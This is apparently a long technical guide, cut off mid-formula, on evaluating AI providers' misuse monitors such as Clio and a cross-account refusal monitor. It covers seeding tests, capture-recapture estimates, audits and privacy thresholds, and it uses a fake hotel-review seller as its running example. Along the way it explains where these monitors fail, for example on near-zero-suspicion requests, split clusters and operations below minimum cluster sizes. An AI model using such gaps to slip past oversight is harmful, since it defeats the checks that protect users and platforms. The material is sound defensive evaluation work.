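Account details can add evidence. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* (2025) reports that 21 of 68 accounts in one suspicious group had automatically generated usernames, often with generic profile pictures and empty biographies. It also describes accounts that posted within five minutes of each other. An AI provider could similarly compare registration details and request times. Such signs don't prove bad intent. Iannucci and colleagues point out that people also coordinate for good causes, and that a human analyst has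 to tell the difference.

Reviewers who see only summaries lack much of this evidence. Tamkin and colleagues asked raters to compare 200 conversations with Clio's summaries of them. Half of the conversations were random, and Anthropic's safety tools had flagged the other half. The raters judged 96% of the summaries accurate. The main problem was that summaries of long conversations on several topics sometimes left out requests, while usually keeping the more harmful ones. A reviewer could therefore mistake a mostly innocent conversation for an abusive one.

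Even accurate summaries leave out the hotels' names, so a reviewer could read all thousand of the seller's and see only ordinary travel writing.

Labels and groupings introduce further errors. The raters checked 183 clusters and found that 99% of titles were accurate for random conversations and 96% for flagged ones. Most of the inaccurate titles for flagged conversations described the type of harm too vaguely. On average, 3% of the conversations in a cluster didn't clearly belong there. In a test on artificial conversations, Clio put 94% of ordinary ones in the right category but 84% of concerning ones. Tamkin and colleagues think part of that gap exists because the model that wrote the test data tended to avoid producing harmful examples, which made them less realistic.

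### Compare clusters with a second score

Reviewing only the flagged clusters can't show what a monitor missed, but comparing two automated scores can suggest where to look. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate how concerning each conversation was, from 1 to 5, in a random sample from Claude.ai. They then compared each cluster's average score with the share of its conversations that Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged. The correlation across clusters was 0.71, which means each measure accounts for only about half of the variation in the other.

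The most useful clusters are those where concern and classifier flags disagree. High concern with few flags suggests that the classifiers are missing misuse. For example, they often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit text. They flagged 60% of conversations in a cluster about writing an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% in one about unconstrained role-play with sensitive themes.

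Many flags in a cluster of low concern suggest false alarms. Examples from this comparison include the résumés and game statistics described earlier, and a harmless cluster about choosing profile pictures. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that résumés trigger the classifiers because they contain a lot of personal information, which is also common in prohibited attempts to track people.

These percentages alone aren't enough to calculate the classifiers' recall. Recall in the role-play cluster would be 31% if every conversation there broke the rules, but 62% if only half did and every flag was correct. Someone would have to label a sample of both flagged and unflagged conversations to find out which figure is closer.

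For this comparison, Tamkin and colleagues treated the concern score as ground truth. They had checked it against human ratings of the 200 conversations mentioned above and found a rank correlation of 0.84. But half of those conversations had already been flagged, so the sample contained far more harmful material than ordinary traffic. That probably raised the correlation, because separating plainly harmful conversations from ordinary ones is easier than ranking borderline cases.

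Both measures also depend on the content of each conversation. The hotel seller's requests would get low concern scores and few flags, so both measures would wrongly indicate that the cluster was harmless. Such a cluster wouldn't appear on the published plot, which omits clusters with average scores below 1.75 for readability. Agreement between the measures is therefore reassuring only about misuse that at least one of them can detect.

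Anthropic takes no automatic action on clusters alone because of errors like these. Tamkin and colleagues warn that banning everyone in a flagged cluster could punish users who have broken no rules, and that Clio can't definitively establish what a user intended. Even if a cluster's label were correct, a 3% rate of misplaced conversations would mean 30 in a cluster of 1,000. The researchers argue that automated enforcement would need more rigorous analysis and human oversight.

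### A monitor that accumulates evidence across accounts

Brown and colleagues built a monitor that does act automatically, by refusing requests. It reduces the risk of acting on a cluster alone by having a language model check the evidence first. Each new request goes through these steps:

1. A small language model, GPT-4.1 mini, reads the request and its context and gives it a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
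2. The system embeds the context and adds it to a running cluster or starts a new one.
3. The cluster stores its suspicious entries, removes duplicates and ranks the rest by score.
4. The system calls for a second check if the request is suspicious enough by itself, or if the cluster has accumulated enough evidence from other sessions.
5. GPT-4.1 mini, with different instructions, reads the request alongside the cluster's most suspicious earlier entries and decides whether to allow it.

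The system measures the accumulated evidence by adding up the cluster's k highest scores and comparing the total with a threshold. It also requires at least k entries above a minimum score. If k is 3 and the threshold is 1.5, scores of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5 would trigger the second check, although a monitor that refused only single requests above 0.8 would allow all three.

The instructions for the second check tell the model to give more weight to evidence from different sessions than to repetition within one, and not to refuse a request merely because it mentions a software vulnerability. In tests, the monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up across sessions. Longer conversations made much less difference after an early rise in flagging, so most of the benefit seems to come from comparing sessions.

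Running clusters keep the process fast. If a million earlier requests are grouped into 10,000 clusters, the system compares a new request with 10,000 centres instead of a million requests.

Brown and colleagues tested the monitor on 50 simulated cyberattack campaigns mixed into benign records from coding agents and web chats, and repeated the test five times with new benign samples. They compared it with a standard monitor that used the same language model but judged each context alone.

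| Benign conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Benign conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | Across accounts, stricter threshold | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Across accounts, looser threshold | 85.0% | 4.30% |
| 100 | Standard | 85.0% | 9.01% |

The benefit is clearest in the last two rows, where the standard monitor had to refuse about twice as many benign conversations as the other monitor to catch 85% of campaigns. With only 50 campaigns, chance could move a figure such as 65.8% by about 13 percentage points in either direction. The difference between the monitors is more reliable than either figure alone because both were tested on the same campaigns.

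These figures measure recall by operation, since one refusal counts as catching a campaign, but they also limit precision by conversation. With 100 benign conversations per harmful one, a false-positive rate of 1.47% means the monitor would refuse 1.47 benign conversations for every harmful one. Even if it refused every harmful conversation, its precision would be only 40%. With ten benign conversations per harmful one and a false-positive rate of 3.09%, precision could be at most 76%.

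In the running example, a 1.47% rate would mean refusing about 147,000 benign conversations a week. Even if the monitor also refused all 1,000 of the hotel seller's conversations, its precision would be below 0.7%. Recall by operation would be almost meaningless for an operation this size, because a monitor that refused 1.47% of conversations at random would refuse about 15 of the seller's, and the seller would almost certainly count as caught.

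The 147,000 figure illustrates the scale of the problem but isn't a forecast. The real rate could be much lower than in a test full of coding agents, because most people who use a general assistant ask for nothing that resembles a cyberattack. But a cluster collects more mildly suspicious benign requests as traffic grows, so with fixed thresholds, more clusters would trigger the second check. A provider would have to choose new thresholds, which would also change recall. Brown and colleagues found that the monitor works best when the provider can filter the traffic first so that benign conversations don't swamp the harmful ones.

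The test also used a simplified refusal rule. Brown and colleagues prohibited exercises from security competitions, which many people do legitimately, because the exercises provided realistic tasks with clear labels. A provider that allowed them would label the data differently and get different error rates.

Some misuse would never trigger the second check, because the method works only when individual requests look at least slightly suspicious. Each request for a fake hotel review would probably score near zero, so the evidence wouldn't accumulate no matter how many requests the seller made.

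Testers spent two months trying to evade the monitor, which led to improvements, but Brown and colleagues concluded that a determined attacker could still hide some evidence. The exercise also showed that ambiguous examples caused false alarms by staying in a cluster's memory too long. To reduce these false alarms, the final version removes duplicates and ranks the remaining entries.

### Results on real social media operations

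Researchers have tested detectors for coordinated social media accounts on a public collection of data from 26 real operations, which includes labelled accounts and a control group of ordinary users. Iannucci and colleagues (2025) compared 20 methods on this collection. The table gives precision and recall by account for three of the methods on four of the operations. The combined method, which they developed, compares when accounts use the same hashtags, reposts, mentions and links.

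| Operation in the collection | Similar text: precision / recall | Synchronised hashtags: precision / recall | Combined method: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 58% / 78% | 100% / 14% | 100% / 3% |
| Russia 2 | 26% / 58% | 100% / 21% | 100% / 2% |
| Iran 3 | 14% / 45% | 95% / 34% | 100% / 9% |
| China 2 | 1% / 71% | 90% / 5% | 100% / 3% |

Matching similar text found many of the accounts, but in the Chinese operation about 99% of the accounts it selected were innocent. The combined method's best cluster contained no innocent accounts in any of these cases, but it held at most 9% of the operation. The method did better on an Armenian operation, recovering 55% of it without flagging any innocent accounts. Iannucci and colleagues suggest that combining several types of activity can break a group into smaller clusters. Khilar's two-scale test similarly flagged groups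 that were almost entirely correct but contained less than a third of the campaign.

*Statistical Detectability of Coordination* (Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä, 2026) tested a different method on the same 26 operations. For each pair of accounts, the method calculates the probability p that chance alone would make the two act so close together in time on the same posts, links or hashtags. It converts p to a score, −ln p − 1, which averages zero for independent accounts, then searches for a group whose members score highly with each other.

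When this method used reposts of the same post, its median F1 was 0.62, compared with 0.39 for the best earlier method. But 0.62 was the best result from 28 combinations of activity type and definition of chance, and the method was given the true size of the group, which a real investigator wouldn't know. With the same definition of chance, the median F1 across all seven types of activity was 0.40. Pooling all seven types gave a median precision of only 4% to 22%, depending on the definition of chance, so most accounts in the selected groups belonged to ordinary users.

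A tightly connected group is therefore weak evidence of an operation, even if a statistical test rules out chance. Under the definition of chance that gave the 0.62 result, the theory predicted that detection would be hard or impossible in 36 combinations of operation and activity. The test found a significant pattern in 35 of them, but the selected accounts matched the operation better than a random selection in only 12.

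The theory also shows why the number of accounts matters. If k of n accounts belong to an operation, the method can detect that a group exists when the average score between its members exceeds about

√n / (k − 1)

For the hotel seller's 40 accounts among 2 million, the required average score is 36. In the labelled operations, average scores ranged from 0.37 to 3.43, depending on the definition of chance. If a filter left only 1,000 accounts, including all 40 of the seller's, the required average would fall to about 0.8. The formula assumes that ordinary accounts act independently, so benign coordination would make detection harder than the formula predicts.

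Even the scores on real operations may be too optimistic. The control accounts in the collection have at most 100 posts each on the dates sampled, so they can look different from the operation's accounts partly because of how the data was collected. Iannucci and colleagues suspect this because the crudest definitions of chance, which ignore people's daily rhythms and reactions to popular posts, gave the best results. The collection may also lack operations that hid better.

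Other published scores are higher. *Adaptive Causal Coordination Detection for Social Media* (2026) reports an F1 of 87.3% for a method that learns partly from labelled examples, on data that include a Twitter dataset of Russian troll accounts. Scores from different datasets aren't directly comparable, because F1 depends on prevalence. A detector with 80% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would have an F1 of 88% if half of the accounts belonged to operations, but only 0.3% in the running example, where 1 account in 50,000 does.

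## Seed the data with known abuse, and estimate what was missed

Reviewing flagged clusters can establish a monitor's precision, but it doesn't reveal the operations the monitor missed. To measure recall for particular kinds of operation, an evaluator can plant examples in the data, knowing every account that belongs to them, and count how many the monitor finds. Estimating how many real operations went unnoticed requires other evidence, such as the overlap between two separate ways of finding them.

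### The precedent in disease surveillance

Health departments monitor daily counts of hospital visits for early signs of an outbreak. They have few labelled outbreaks to test their alarms on, so researchers add simulated ones to real records.

Jackson, Baer and colleagues (2007), in *A simulation study comparing aberration detection algorithms for syndromic surveillance*, compared six alarm methods using records from nine emergency departments around Seattle. They chose four conditions, which averaged 2, 10, 35 and 60 cases a day. They then simulated 310 outbreaks, which copied the shapes of five historical ones, lasted 1 to 32 days and added 5 to 50 cases. They added each outbreak to each condition's counts on 183 start dates in 2004, producing 226,920 test datasets.

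They set every method's threshold so that it raised an alarm on an average of one day in 100 in the original records. At that rate, the best method detected 54% of the outbreaks, and the other five detected between 34% and 45%. The best method was a regression that predicted each day's count from the weekday, month, holidays and long-term trend.

The best method's recall varied widely around that average. It caught 85% of outbreaks in the condition with 2 cases a day, but only 28% in the one with 60. For influenza-like illness, which averaged 35 cases a day, it detected 35 extra cases on a single day 84% of the time. Spreading those cases over two days reduced detection to between 55% and 74%, and 20 extra cases on one day raised an alarm 46% of the time. Overall recall therefore depends on the mix of outbreaks the researchers chose to simulate, just as recall for planted operations depends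 on the mix of operations planted.

Detection seemed to improve as some outbreaks lasted longer, which Jackson and colleagues attributed to chance. A method that raises an alarm one day in 100 has about a 27% chance of raising at least one in any 32 days, with or without an outbreak. An evaluator can correct for this, as Khilar did, by ignoring alarms that the monitor also raises without the planted operation.

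Jackson and colleagues also avoided calling the 1-in-100 rate a false-positive rate, because the original records might have contained real outbreaks. AI traffic can contain undiscovered operations too. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found huge spikes in daily conversations late in WildChat-4.8M, a larger release of the public ChatGPT collection, and excluded everything from September 2024 onwards to avoid most of this non-conversational activity. An evaluator who treated all of that traffic as benign would count a monitor's correct flags as errors. *Epidemic features affecting the performance of outbreak detection algorithms* partly addressed this problem by marking known real emergencies in its records before adding simulated ones.

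### How to run a seeding test

An AI provider can follow the same design:

1. Choose a range of operation sizes and dispersions.
2. Build several different operations for each combination.
3. Insert them into copies of real traffic, before any sampling or filtering.
4. Run the pipeline with its normal settings and thresholds.
5. Ask reviewers who don't know what was planted to judge the flagged clusters.
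6. Run the same traffic without the planted operations, and subtract the detections that occur anyway.
7. Plot recall against size and dispersion.

Suppose a provider tests 20 operations at each combination of three sizes and three dispersions. The table shows how many of the 20 an imaginary monitor finds for each combination.

| Conversations a week | From 10 accounts | From 40 accounts | From 200 accounts |
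|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 18 | 16 | 7 |
| 5,000 | 20 | 20 | 17 |

Recall is 80% in the middle cell, which matches the hotel seller's operation of 1,000 conversations from 40 accounts. For operations of 40 accounts, recall would reach 50% at roughly 400 conversations a week, and that threshold is more useful to the provider than the overall recall of 63%. The number of tasks should be a third dimension, because an operation that spreads its requests over 20 tasks may be split across 20 clusters.

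Inserting all 180 operations at once would add 372,000 conversations, or almost 4% of the week's traffic. This would make misuse far more common than it is in reality, and the planted operations might cluster together. The provider should instead insert one operation, or a few unrelated ones, into each copy of the data.

A provider can make repeated runs cheaper by reusing Clio's summaries of real conversations. Clio summarises each conversation separately, so a planted operation can't change those summaries. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that this step, called facet extraction, accounts for $45.00 of the $48.81 it costs to run Clio on 100,000 conversations. At those 2024 prices, 180 full runs on 10 million conversations each would cost about $880,000. Spreading the runs over ten different weeks and reusing each week's summaries would reduce that to about $114,000.

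The planted conversations have to pass through every stage. If the evaluator inserted finished summaries that mentioned the six hotels, the test would skip the step that removes their names, and the monitor would look better than it is. The planted accounts also need plausible ages, payment details and request times if the monitor uses them.

Reviewers should not know whether a dataset contains a planted operation, because those who know it does will keep looking until they find one. A separate team should hold the list of planted accounts, and some datasets should contain none. *Insider Threat Detection in PRODIGAL* applied this principle to software when it tested a system for finding employees who abuse their access. The system searched real data without prior information about which threat scenarios the data contained or when they occurred.

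Few teams could review 180 complete datasets by hand, but a team could run the automated stages on all of them, then mix a sample of the flagged clusters into the reviewers' ordinary work. If the automated stages flag 80% of the planted operations and reviewers recognise 75% of those, recall for the whole process is 60%. The team holding the list must stop the reviewers' decisions from triggering suspensions, while passing on any real abuse the reviewers discover.

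### Where to get the planted operations

The evaluator can replay past cases, write synthetic transcripts or have staff run live test accounts. Each source carries a different risk of leakage, which here means any information that makes a planted operation easier to find than a real one.

| Source | Realism | Leakage | Effect on real statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed cases | real text and behaviour, but only from operations someone caught | high if staff tuned the monitor on the same cases | none in a separate copy |
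| Synthetic transcripts | wording and behaviour differ from real users' | the writing model's style may link the transcripts | none in a separate copy |
| Live test accounts | includes registration, payment and timing | low if testers know little about the monitor | adds to usage counts and baselines |

Replayed cases have the most realistic text, and an evaluator can shrink a large operation by keeping only some of its accounts. However, the cases come from operations that somebody caught. *TeleTwin*, which studies influence campaigns on Telegram, warns that labels based on platforms' takedowns are biased towards what platforms already detect. If clustering found the original case, replaying it mostly tests whether clustering can find it again. Cases that were found in other ways, after the provider had finalized the monitor's settings, make a fairer test.

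Replayed conversations may also contain victims' personal details, so only staff authorized to read the originals should handle them. The conversations can stand out in a new week's traffic if they refer to old events. The evaluator can reduce that problem by inserting them into data from around the time they were written.

Synthetic transcripts avoid these difficulties and are easy to produce in any quantity, but language models imitate users poorly. In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026), a language model scored how closely messages resembled a real user's. Real WildChat messages averaged 4.07, while a model's reconstructions of them averaged 2.94. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found that simulated customers were too wordy, polite and cooperative. AI agents succeeded 63.6% of the time with real people and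 up to 77.8% with simulated customers.

Checking transcripts individually isn't enough. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) points out that simulated and real users can differ in ways that appear only when whole sets of conversations are compared. For example, each fake review request might look plausible, while all thousand have nearly the same length. A clustering monitor could group them by length, and the test would count the operation as found.

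A control group can expose this kind of leakage. The evaluator uses the same model to write ordinary, unrelated requests and assigns them to another 40 accounts. If the monitor groups these accounts as often as it groups the planted operation, it's probably detecting the model's style. This is a real risk, since a simple classifier in *TeleTwin* ranked a model-written post as more artificial than a real one 96% of the time.

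Replacing the ordinary traffic with synthetic text causes a larger error. *TeleTwin* inserted 20 kinds of fictional campaign, each with 5, 10 or 20 channels, into real Telegram data and made three versions of each. A detector that compared the meaning of posts separated campaign channels from ordinary ones almost perfectly when each campaign channel posted four campaign messages a day. When each posted one vaguer message a day, an analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would have found, on average, at most one campaign channel.

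The researchers then placed campaigns among simulated channels. The same detector ranked a campaign channel above an ordinary one only 57% to 61% of the time, where 50% would be chance. The simulated ordinary channels were about 40 times as similar to one another as real channels were, so the campaign no longer stood out. Part of the drop may have come from the campaign channels publishing over four times as many ordinary posts in the simulation, but either way, real traffic is the safer background for these tests.

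Live test accounts are the most complete test. *Facade* (2024) describes a system that Google uses to detect insiders who misuse their access. To test it, fifteen volunteer employees spent two supervised weeks looking for sensitive information outside their normal work, and investigators later identified 980 related events in the logs. The organisers gave the volunteers goals but no detailed plans or target files, which kept the attacks independent of the system's design. In a company with more than 100,000 employees, investigating the ten people the system ranked as most suspicious each day would have found three or four of the fifteen. That estimate assumes investigators would recognise every attacker they examined.

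Such exercises are hard to repeat often. *Practical Machine Learning for Cloud Intrusion Detection* (2017) describes them as the best source of test data but notes that they are expensive, and that identifying the testers' sessions afterwards takes a long time even when they keep careful notes. An AI provider can avoid much of that work by automatically recording the identifier of every test conversation.

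Testers should use invented targets, never publish the output, and remove their activity from the provider's records afterwards. A thousand test conversations are only 0.01% of a week's traffic in the running example, but they would increase a cluster of 4,000 genuine hotel-review requests by a quarter. If they remained in the data, published usage figures would be wrong, and the monitor's baseline for hotel reviews would be too high.

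### What Clio's 94% accuracy measures

The best-known accuracy figure for this kind of monitoring comes from synthetic data, but not from a seeding test. Tamkin and colleagues began with 20 broad topics, such as financial planning. Claude divided each topic into narrower ones, wrote requests in 15 languages and continued the conversations, producing 19,476 chats.

Clio summarised the chats and formed its own base clusters. The researchers then had it assign each base cluster to the best match among the 20 original topics. It put 94% of the chats under the correct topic, compared with about 5% for random guessing.

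That figure measures how well Clio recovers common topics. At the hotel seller's prevalence, an operation would supply about two of the 19,476 chats, and misclassifying both would lower accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. A fake hotel review grouped with genuine ones would also count as correct if the cluster was filed under travel, even though a monitor looking for the seller could then miss it entirely.

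The manual checks of 200 summaries and 183 base clusters have a similar limit. Reviewers who look inside a cluster can see whether its members belong there, but not whether other members of the same operation are scattered elsewhere. Tamkin and colleagues report a combined accuracy of 97% for 5,904 reviewed assignments to base clusters, and the same figure for 1,094 assignments at the next level of the hierarchy. Even so, all 25 conversations from one of the seller's accounts could have accurate summaries and sit in sensible clusters without anyone noticing the other 39 accounts.

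### Count operations, not conversations

In the imaginary test above, the monitor found 16 of 20 operations like the hotel seller's. The exact 95% confidence interval for its recall runs from about 56% to 94%, so 20 operations are too few to distinguish a monitor that misses almost half of such operations from one that misses hardly any.

A perfect score also leaves room for error. If true recall is R, the chance of finding all n operations is Rⁿ. With R at 86%, a monitor would still find 20 out of 20 about 5% of the time, since 0.86²⁰ is 0.049. The one-sided 95% lower limit after a perfect score is

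0.05^(1/n)

which is 86% for 20 operations. To support a claim that recall is at least 90%, a monitor would have to find 29 out of 29. For 95%, it would have to find 59 out of 59. If recall is near 80%, estimating it to within ten percentage points takes about 62 operations.

Counting conversations makes these intervals look narrower. The 20 planted operations contain 20,000 conversations, and if the monitor found 16,000 of them, a standard calculation would put recall between 79.4% and 80.6%. That calculation treats every conversation as a separate test, but if one cluster exposes an entire operation, the operation's thousand conversations should count as only one success.

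An evaluator can get a better interval by repeatedly drawing 20 whole operations at random from the original 20, with replacement, and calculating recall each time. *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) did this with whole conversations. If the original recall was 100%, every draw also gives 100%, so the formula above is better.

Inserting one operation into 100 different weeks shows how much the surrounding traffic affects detection of that operation. Estimating how well the monitor detects other operations requires building more of them, because a different seller might write prompts that the monitor never groups. Jackson and colleagues' 226,920 datasets likewise drew on only five historical outbreaks, so their interval of 52% to 56% for the best method is weak evidence about outbreaks with other shapes.

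To use results from all nine combinations of size and dispersion, the evaluator can fit a curve such as

ln(R / (1 − R)) = a + b × ln(conversations) + c × ln(accounts)

The evaluator fits a, b and c to the data, and the curve then estimates recall for operation sizes that weren't tested. The curve can mislead if recall jumps suddenly, as it might when an operation becomes large enough to get its own cluster, so the plot should also show the raw counts.

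Confidence intervals don't account for differences between planted and future abuse. Suppose the 20 planted operations include five each of review fraud, search-engine spam, romance fraud and covert resale. A monitor that found every operation of the first three types but only one resale operation would have 80% recall overall and 20% for resale. If the evaluator hadn't thought to include resale, measured recall would have been 100%.

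Planted operations resemble abuse that somebody already knows about, so recall measured on them is probably too optimistic for new kinds of abuse. *Facade* similarly argues that past attacks are too alike to train a model to catch novel ones. One way to estimate the drop in recall is to leave out a whole type of abuse while developing the monitor and then test on it. Another is to have some of the operations designed by people who haven't seen the monitor.

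### Estimate the total from two detection channels

Capture-recapture uses real detections to estimate how many operations nobody found. Ecologists developed it to count animals. They catch and tag some, release them, and later catch a second group. If a fifth of the second group have tags, the first catch probably included about a fifth of the population.

For AI misuse, the two catches could be the operations found by clustering and those found through payment records. Suppose clustering found 30 in a year, payment records found 20, and 6 appear on both lists. Clustering found 6 of the payment team's 20, so its recall seems to be 30%. If it found 30% of all operations, there were about 100:

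N = n₁ × n₂ / m = 30 × 20 / 6 = 100

Here n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the two lists and m is the overlap. This formula tends to overestimate the total when the numbers are small. *Hepatitis A surveillance*, which compared two systems for recording cases, used Chapman's correction:

N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1 = 31 × 21 / 7 − 1 = 92

The two channels found 44 different operations between them, so roughly 48 to 56 went unnoticed. Clustering found about a third of the estimated total, and both channels together found a little under half.

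The small overlap makes the estimate very uncertain. The same study's formula for the 95% interval is

N ± 1.96 × √[(n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)(n₁ − m)(n₂ − m) / ((m + 1)²(m + 2))]

which gives 92 ± 46, or 46 to 138 operations. The lower end is barely above the 44 already found.

The method also depends on strong assumptions. *Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands* names four: the population stays the same, analysts can match cases across the lists, the lists are independent, and every case has the same chance of appearing on a given list. All four are doubtful for AI operations.

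Matching is hard because the two channels may find different parts of the same operation. If clustering caught 8 of the hotel seller's accounts and payment records caught 12 others, analysts might count one seller as two. Missing two such matches would cut the overlap from 6 to 4 and raise the basic estimate from 100 to 150.

Dependence can cause even larger errors. If the clustering team passes its leads to the payment team, an operation on one list becomes more likely to appear on the other. The overlap grows, and the estimated total falls. The odds ratio measures this dependence. It's 1 for independent channels and above 1 when being on one list makes an operation more likely to be on the other. In the example, clustering alone found 24 operations and payment records alone found 14, so

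unseen operations = odds ratio × 24 × 14 / 6

| True odds ratio | Operations nobody found | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 28 | 72 |
| 1 | 56 | 100 |
| 2 | 112 | 156 |
| 3 | 168 | 212 |

All four rows have the same two lists and the same overlap. Nothing in those numbers can tell the evaluator which row is correct.

*Bayesian estimation of a cancer population by capture-recapture* illustrates the problem with cancer records. It estimated 958, 814 and 766 breast cancer cases from three pairs of sources. The pair that gave 958 had an odds ratio of 0.52, so a case in one source was less likely to be in the other. Combining those two sources and comparing them with the third reduced the estimate to 803.

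For AI operations, the odds ratio is more likely to be above 1, even if the teams never share information. Suppose there are 50 large operations and 100 small ones, and each channel independently finds half of the large ones and 5% of the small ones. On average, each channel finds 30 operations, and about 13 appear on both lists. The basic formula gives a total of about 71, less than half of the true 150. The estimate is too low because large operations dominate both lists, and their overlap makes each channel look better at finding small ones than it is.

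Analysing large and small operations separately would remove this bias in principle, but each channel finds only about five of the small ones, and the expected overlap is 0.25. In most years the channels would have no small operations in common, so the evaluator could conclude little about the operations that are hardest to detect.

A third channel gives some evidence about dependence between the other two. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* strongly recommends at least three sources for this reason. *Capture–Recapture Method for Estimating Annual Incidence of Imported Dengue, France, 2007–2010* used odds ratios to measure dependence among three surveillance systems. For example, suppose outside reports reveal 24 operations, of which clustering had already found 8. If payment records had found 4 of those 8 but only 2 of the other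 16, the odds ratio would be 7, which suggests that clustering and payment records tend to find the same operations.

Even with three channels, the estimate leaves out operations that none of them could detect, so it's best to treat it as a rough minimum when positive dependence between the channels seems likely.

### Audit unflagged traffic and follow up outside reports

Random audits don't require independent channels, but they need large samples. If reviewers read 1,000 unflagged conversations and find no misuse, the 95% upper limit on its prevalence is about 3 in 1,000. In a week with 10 million conversations, up to 30,000 could still be abusive, enough for 30 operations like the hotel seller's. To lower the limit to 1 in 10,000, reviewers would have to read about 30,000 conversations and find no misuse. They would also have to recognise each fake review from a single conversation, which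 is usually impossible.

Auditing clusters is more practical, because reviewers can count repeated hotel names or compare accounts. Suppose a monitor flags 100 of 10,000 clusters, and reviewers confirm that 40 of them contain operations. The reviewers then check a random 200 of the 9,900 unflagged clusters and find operations in two. At that rate, the monitor missed about 99 clusters, so its estimated recall by cluster is 40 out of 139, or 29%. The 95% interval for the number missed is about 12 to 353, which corresponds to a recall of 10% to 77%.

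Reviewers can find more missed operations by concentrating on clusters that nearly passed the threshold, but they then have to scale each sample's result to the size of its group. If 5 of 100 sampled near misses contain operations, and there are 900 near misses, the estimate for that group is 45. If a sample of 100 from the other 9,000 clusters contains none, the estimate is zero but the upper limit is about 270, so most of the uncertainty comes from the clusters that look least suspicious.

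Reports from outside the company can reveal operations that an audit would probably miss, as WhatsApp's lead did for OpenAI. For every confirmed report, the provider should check whether its monitor had flagged the operation before the report arrived. If it had flagged 3 of 12, recall for reported operations is 25%, with an interval from about 5% to 57%. Staff have to use the monitor's original records, because once they know which hotels to search for, they could easily find a cluster that nobody would have noticed earlier.

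The dates in those records also show how much warning the monitor gave. *Evaluating Detection of an Inhalational Anthrax Outbreak* measured how much time automated surveillance could save compared with waiting for doctors to diagnose a case. A provider can likewise calculate the time between its first flag and the outside report. However, reported operations aren't a random sample. A fraud that reaches victims on another platform is much more likely to be reported than one whose output nobody recognises as fake, and recall could differ greatly between the two.

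## Set minimum group sizes: privacy against the ability to see small operations

Providers that show clusters to analysts or publish them usually hide the smallest ones. They do this with an aggregation threshold, the minimum number of accounts or conversations a cluster needs before anyone may see it. The threshold protects people whose conversations are unusual, but it also hides small operations, because both form small clusters.

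### What a minimum count protects

Suppose a person with a rare illness asks the assistant about it in 60 separate conversations. Those conversations might form a cluster labeled with the illness and its treatment. A minimum of 50 conversations wouldn't hide this cluster, but a minimum of 25 accounts would. Clio applies both kinds of minimum, which Anthropic says keeps the system from exposing rare topics that might be specific to individuals.

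Liu and colleagues describe this protection as loosely based on k-anonymity, which requires every record in a published dataset to match at least k − 1 others on any attribute that could identify someone. It hides which member of a group a record belongs to, but not what the whole group has in common. If 60 employees of one firm asked about the same planned layoffs, their cluster would pass both minimums, and its label could reveal the plan.

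Clio therefore also uses a language model to check each label and remove clusters that are too specific. Tamkin and colleagues treat information as private if it could identify a village of 100 people or a business of 15. In a test on 5,000 conversations, the model flagged private information in about 10% of the original conversations, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the cluster labels. The drop from 1.5% to none reflects both the minimum group sizes and the summarising of whole clusters, so the test doesn't show how much the minimums contribute.

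Neither the paper nor its appendices give Clio's actual minimums. Annamalai and colleagues use 50 conversations as an example, a reasonable figure to apply to the hotel seller case.

### When the seller's cluster survives

If the seller's 1,000 conversations form their own cluster, whether that cluster meets the minimum size depends on how many of them are sampled. If each conversation is sampled with probability p, that number follows a binomial distribution. The table also includes an invented minimum of 25 accounts.

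| Sample of conversations | Seller's conversations (average) | Seller's accounts (average) | Chance of at least 50 conversations | Chance of at least 25 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 40 | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 100 | 37 | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 5% | 50 | 29 | 52% | 94% |
| 3% | 30 | 21 | 0.04% | 16% |
| 1% | 10 | 9 | almost zero | almost zero |

If a cluster must contain at least m conversations and a fraction p of all conversations is sampled, an operation in its own cluster has about an even chance of meeting the minimum when it sends m/p conversations. With a minimum of 50, that is 500 conversations for a 10% sample and 5,000 for a 1% sample. To have a 95% chance in a 10% sample, the operation would need to send about 620. If the minimum is 50 accounts instead, the seller can't meet it at any sample size, because the seller has only 40 accounts.

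These figures are based on perfect clustering. If the clustering mixed the seller's conversations with 4,000 genuine requests for hotel reviews, the cluster would have about 500 conversations in a 10% sample and would easily pass the minimum, but its label would probably describe ordinary travel writing. Better clustering can therefore make a small operation less visible to anyone who sees only the clusters above the minimum.

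Anthropic merges some of the clusters that are too small to release, so some published clusters combine unrelated activities. In a 1% sample, the seller's ten conversations might be merged with 40 others about restaurant menus and wedding speeches. The merged cluster would meet the minimum size, but its label probably wouldn't mention fake reviews.

An evaluator can measure this loss in a seeding test by scoring the same planted operations with and without the minimums. In the imaginary test described earlier, the monitor found 113 of 180 operations, including 47 that used only ten accounts. If each of those 47 had its own cluster, a minimum of 25 accounts would hide them all, and recall would fall from 63% to at most 37%.

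### The limit under differential privacy

Differential privacy gives a stronger guarantee by adding random noise to what the provider releases. Liu and colleagues use the standard definition. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets x and x′ that differ by one record and any set of outputs E,

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a small allowance for cases where the main guarantee fails. If one record contains everything one account sends, the definition also limits how well anyone can detect an operation from the released data.

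Let E be all the outputs that would lead a reader to raise an alarm. Without the operation, the probability of such an output is the false-alarm rate, α. Adding one of the operation's accounts can raise it to at most e^ε α + δ. Adding a second can raise it to at most e^(2ε) α + e^ε δ + δ. After k accounts,

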